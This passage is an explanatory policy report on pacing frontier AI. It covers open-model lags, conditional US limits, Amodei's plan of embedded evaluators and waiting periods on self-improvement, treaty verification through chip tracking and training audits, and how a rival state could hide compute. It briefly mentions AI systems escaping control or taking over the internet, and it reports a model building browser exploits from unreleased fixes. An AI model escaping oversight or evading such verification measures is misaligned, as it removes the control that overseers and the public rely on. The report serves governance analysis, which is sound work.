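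How long that takes depends on the test and the month, as the main estimates show:

| Who measured it | Date | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
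| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lags of individual models vary as widely as the averages. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The testers also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than exercises. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 per network attempt against $85 for the closed models.

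AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will match sudden advances such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

If the pattern holds, a law that kept a dangerous capability out of American products would keep it from the public for four to seven months. If the law stopped American companies from releasing the model at all, followers could not copy it, and the delay could approach the 13 months estimated earlier for China if it could not copy. The delay would be shorter if someone stole the model or an American company published its own.

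The value of that time depends on what people do with it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 apiece. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Browser makers can respond by sending out fixes faster, and a few months' warning would help them do it. A delay is less useful against a model that helps someone design a virus. Drug companies needed about 11 months to get the first Covid-19 vaccines from a published genetic sequence to emergency approval, which was exceptionally fast.

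## Can a limit be written so that a rival cannot exploit it?

Legislators who take the rival argument seriously can pass a limit whose strictness depends on the size of their country's lead or on what the rival does. They can also combine a limit at home with measures that slow the rival, or write a law that carries out a treaty. All of these options require finding out what the rival is doing, which is harder for AI than for most weapons.

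### Limits that end when the lead shrinks

Congress could pass a limit that slows American developers but ends if their lead over China falls below a set margin. Such a limit would apply Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, but none of the federal bills described so far contains one.

The earlier estimates show roughly how much time such a law could provide. If copying keeps recovering half of China's delay and American progress runs at half speed, the American lead measured by public tests starts at 6.5 months and shrinks by one month every four months.

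| Visible lead at which the limit ends | How long half speed could last | How far American progress is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 18 months | 9 months |

Each extra month of margin allows two fewer months of delay. At the present lead, an official who wants a seven-month margin is in effect rejecting any slowdown.

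The law would also need an agreed way to measure the lead. In 2026 different tests put Chinese or open-weight models four to seven months behind, so a limit that required a five-month lead would apply under one test and lapse under another. Companies and governments would have reasons to distort the result too. A Chinese government that wanted the American limit to continue could tell its laboratories to keep their best models private, and the United States might not learn that it had lost its lead until it was too late. An American company that wanted the limit to end could publish a strong open-weight model and help China catch up.

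Legislators could reduce both problems by basing the margin partly on computing power, which is harder to hide than a finished model. They could also loosen the limit in stages, so that a small measurement error would change the permitted pace slightly instead of suspending the law.

### Limits that follow the rival's conduct

A second kind of conditional limit takes effect at once and lapses if the rival goes ahead. Congress used this form in 1992, when it banned nuclear tests unless another country tested. This form works well for acts that everybody can see, but it protects a country only if its companies can resume the banned work quickly.

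Battleships are an example of that last problem. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, with an "escalator" clause that allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans switched their new ships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them, because changing would have delayed ships it needed soon. An AI developer that had dismissed its training team or given up its chips would also face delays if an escape clause allowed it to resume training.

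Under the third kind, Congress would pass a limit now that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent. The United States would never be bound alone, which removes the main objection in the rival argument. If both countries would match a pause but each fears being the only one to keep it, as in a stag hunt, such a law makes the American promise easier to believe. But if each country's limit took effect only once the other's was *in force*, neither would ever take effect. Each limit therefore has to take effect once the other country has *enacted* a matching one.

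Campaigners are trying something similar without the condition. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, says it is working with legislators in several countries on parallel bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One supporter of a British ban described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". That reason for a ban would hold even if no other country passed one.

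A limit that depends on others acting may never take effect. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, so the target stayed at 20%. For AI, legislators could apply testing rules immediately, because these use up very little of the lead, and make only a cap on training, which would use up more, conditional on China accepting a similar one.

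Under the usual arrangement, a president can prevent a limit by doing nothing. Lawmakers could also have the cap begin on a fixed date unless the president reported to Congress that China was proceeding. A president who opposed the cap could still make that report, but would have to defend the evidence for it.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September 2026 plan combines restraint at home with measures to hold China back. It has three steps, though Amodei does not think companies and governments must take them strictly in order.

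The first is to place outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside every frontier company. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei considers having these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and he asked governments to require competitors to do the same.

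In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law is probably part of the reason, since it can prohibit rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Congress could solve this by permitting such agreements or, more simply, by imposing the same limit on all the companies.

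The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements and move to broader ones. The table lists the four levels that The Indian Express describes, with an assessment of what inspectors would need to see and what a government could gain by cheating.

| Level of agreement | What inspectors would need to see | What a secret cheat would gain |
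|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Whether models give such help, and who receives it | Little, if nuclear weapons already deter attack |
| Tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | The models and the test results | An earlier release |
| "Speed limit" on AI that improves AI | How companies use AI in their own research | A growing lead |
| Full global pause | Every large stock of chips | Possibly the whole race |

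Amodei thinks the last level is unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to check. He was not optimistic about the third level either. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), quotes him calling a speed limit "very difficult" because of the military reasons to keep going.

While these talks went on, the United States would tighten its chip controls and act against distillation and the theft of its models. Amodei expects that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides room to negotiate limits.

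On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the second step into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, and it would be "full" if people no longer took part. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

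The speed limit is a waiting period, which Amodei compares to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company would have to study each new frontier model for 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, and it exempts safety research. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Common Dreams appears to have reported this delay as a halt.

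Suppose a company produces two frontier models a year and a waiting period delays each by the full 90 days. American progress would run at half its usual pace, and by the earlier formula China would catch up after 26 months. With a 60-day wait, China would need 39 months, and with a 14-day wait about 14 years. China should take longer than these estimates, since the previous model could keep helping with American research during the wait. It would catch up sooner if its laboratories, under no such rule, began to speed up their own research with AI.

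In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an often critical commentary, Zvi reports that Amodei also backs three bills to tighten export controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location. Zvi agrees with the bills but finds that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than promised, to protect their trade secrets. If Anthropic hesitates to show everything to an American evaluator it chose, a Chinese company will be far more reluctant to admit American inspectors.

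Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would also help China because rules requiring an owner to stay in charge of each model would discourage American companies from publishing open-weight ones. Users downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese technology. This is a real drawback, but a limit confined to the most capable models, such as those that could attack a power grid, would leave American companies free to publish weaker ones, which would be enough for most users.

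### Agreements that bind both countries

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which gave Amodei the phrase for his title. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they believe that no company or country can slow things down alone.

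The letter therefore accepts much of the rival argument but still asks the government to act. Preparing to check compliance with an agreement doesn't reduce the American lead, and a country that hasn't prepared can't slow down safely even if its rival offers to. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi endorses the request partly for this reason and would go further.

That same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went further with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China together delay it to 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the central idea as a treaty on computing power in place of voluntary promises by laboratories. A ten-year delay is far longer than any lead could cover,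 so the plan works only if both governments take part.

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

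That number is so small because sixteen H100s, each performing roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need 23 days. A limit on training is only as reliable as the record of who owns the chips. The researchers think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that better methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

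The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would bind American companies whether or not other countries joined. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's Senate office, mentions no deadline for the international agreements the bill would seek, and no clause that would relax the pause if China refused. A legislator who likes the bill but worries about China could add such a clause without changing the rest.

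Any treaty would need domestic legislation, because American companies, not the government, build the models. Congress passed such a law for the chemical weapons ban in 1998. The law made it a crime for private citizens to possess the weapons and allowed international inspectors into chemical plants, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty would need similar access to data centres. If both countries kept a similar exception, each could shut inspectors out of a site where it was breaking the treaty.

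### Why would China join?

Amodei asks China to accept limits while the United States withholds chips and widens its lead. China has little obvious reason to agree. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. It might negotiate, or it might spend more on its own chips and hide more of its work. The Soviet Union was also behind its rival when it ended the 1958 nuclear test moratorium.

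Amodei answers that a larger lead would make China more willing to bargain. But his timetable of three to five years from September 2026 ends between 2029 and 2031, and the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence by 2030 if governments do nothing. Amodei thought that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. On either forecast, the United States might gain its bargaining position only after the most dangerous systems existed.

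China may also have its own reasons to sign. A Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI would benefit directly from an American slowdown even if China stayed behind, because American systems are the most capable and one that escaped would threaten China too. But this reason applies only if Beijing takes the danger seriously, and the evidence that it does is thin.

The more promising reply is to make the export controls part of the bargain. The 1987 Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. The United States could likewise offer China advanced chips if China accepted the same limits as American companies and kept the chips in registered data centres that inspectors could visit. A promise written into a statute would be more credible than a president's word, because the executive has often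 changed its policy on selling chips.

Amodei wants to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", so this is not his plan. Hawks would object that the United States could not take the chips back if China left the treaty. But it could stop supplying new ones, and old chips lose value quickly. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI. If that is right, the offer is worth more now than it will be once China's own industry improves.

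The United States and China have made a small start, with a dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to use the talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, the officials who know how to test models often lack the power to make decisions, while those with the power lack the knowledge.

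China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues, by contrast, that rules are unusually feasible now because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier, few enough for each government to know them all. Other countries would also want a say, and the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability.

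### What could inspectors check?

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Governments have usually set limits on activities they could check. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for instance, left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect.

For AI, chips are the easiest thing to check. Very few companies can make the best ones, so the parties to a treaty could track each chip from the factory. A chip's location is also hard to fake, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within two milliseconds, it must be no more than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal travels. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that uses this kind of delay to estimate where its chips are, though installing it was optional for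 customers.

Large data centres are visible too. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the construction, the cooling equipment and the electrical substations, and Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the size of the largest sites. But a photograph cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

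Researchers have proposed ways for inspectors to look inside a developer's AI training without exposing every secret. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out a method that resembles a tax audit. The developer saves regular snapshots of a model during training, along with a record of what its chips were doing. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trust and compare the results. If a developer falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 random intervals would catch it about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

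Two untampered runs of the same calculation can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways. Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these differences from tampering in the answers that open models of up to 30 billion parameters give to users. On one model, their method cut the information that a thief could hide in its answers to less than 0.5%. The method helps with model security as well as inspection, but a frontier training run is much larger and more complicated than anything they tested.

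*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches that states could eventually combine to check whether a rival is complying. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. When the paper came out, though, some of the devices did not yet exist, and others had never faced a determined attempt to fool them.

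#### The speed of self-improvement

Nobody can yet reliably check how fast AI is improving AI. The improvements are often ideas or a few lines of code, which satellites and chip counts cannot detect. A company running thousands of AI agents as researchers uses the same kinds of chips, in much the same way, as one serving thousands of customers. To enforce a 90-day wait, inspectors would have to know when the company finished the model, see what every copy did afterwards, and judge whether each task was research. The exemption for safety work makes that last judgement harder, because much safety research can also make a model more capable.

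Any cap on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could achieve two years from now what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, and AI that helped with research would shorten that time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would therefore ban dangerous research as well as large training runs, although a research ban is harder to verify.

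The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue with China to agree on guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Inspectors could start by measuring what share of a company's computing power goes to research, which would give them a rough idea of how fast that research is moving even if they could not read it.

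### Could a rival cheat in secret?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any AI arms control treaty. They argue that the power AI could give a state is also the reason it would cheat. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a precedent for such cheating, and A Plebe's Site adds that developers can work on isolated networks where no outsider can watch.

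The estimate of smuggled chips that Feith cited is so wide that inspectors would not know within a million how many to look for. If China hid 100,000, then at the rate used above, those chips could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in less than five days and one fifty times larger in about eight months. The government could spread the chips over fourteen sites of ten megawatts each, which would look like ordinary factories from above. Training across separate sites is harder than in one building, but researchers have already trained modest models over the internet.

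Whether a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter depends on what the treaty allows everyone else to do. If honest countries kept their chips and the treaty only slowed their research, the cheat would probably remain behind, because 100,000 chips is less than 2% of Feith's figure for one year's production of a single type of Nvidia chip. If the treaty had shut down the big data centres, the same project could be the most powerful in the world.

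A moderate limit, such as a testing rule, can tolerate imperfect inspection because a country that cheated would gain little more than an earlier release. A total ban on frontier training needs much stronger verification because even a small hidden project could win the race, and people who fear a rival's victory have good reason to demand that verification before they accept a ban.
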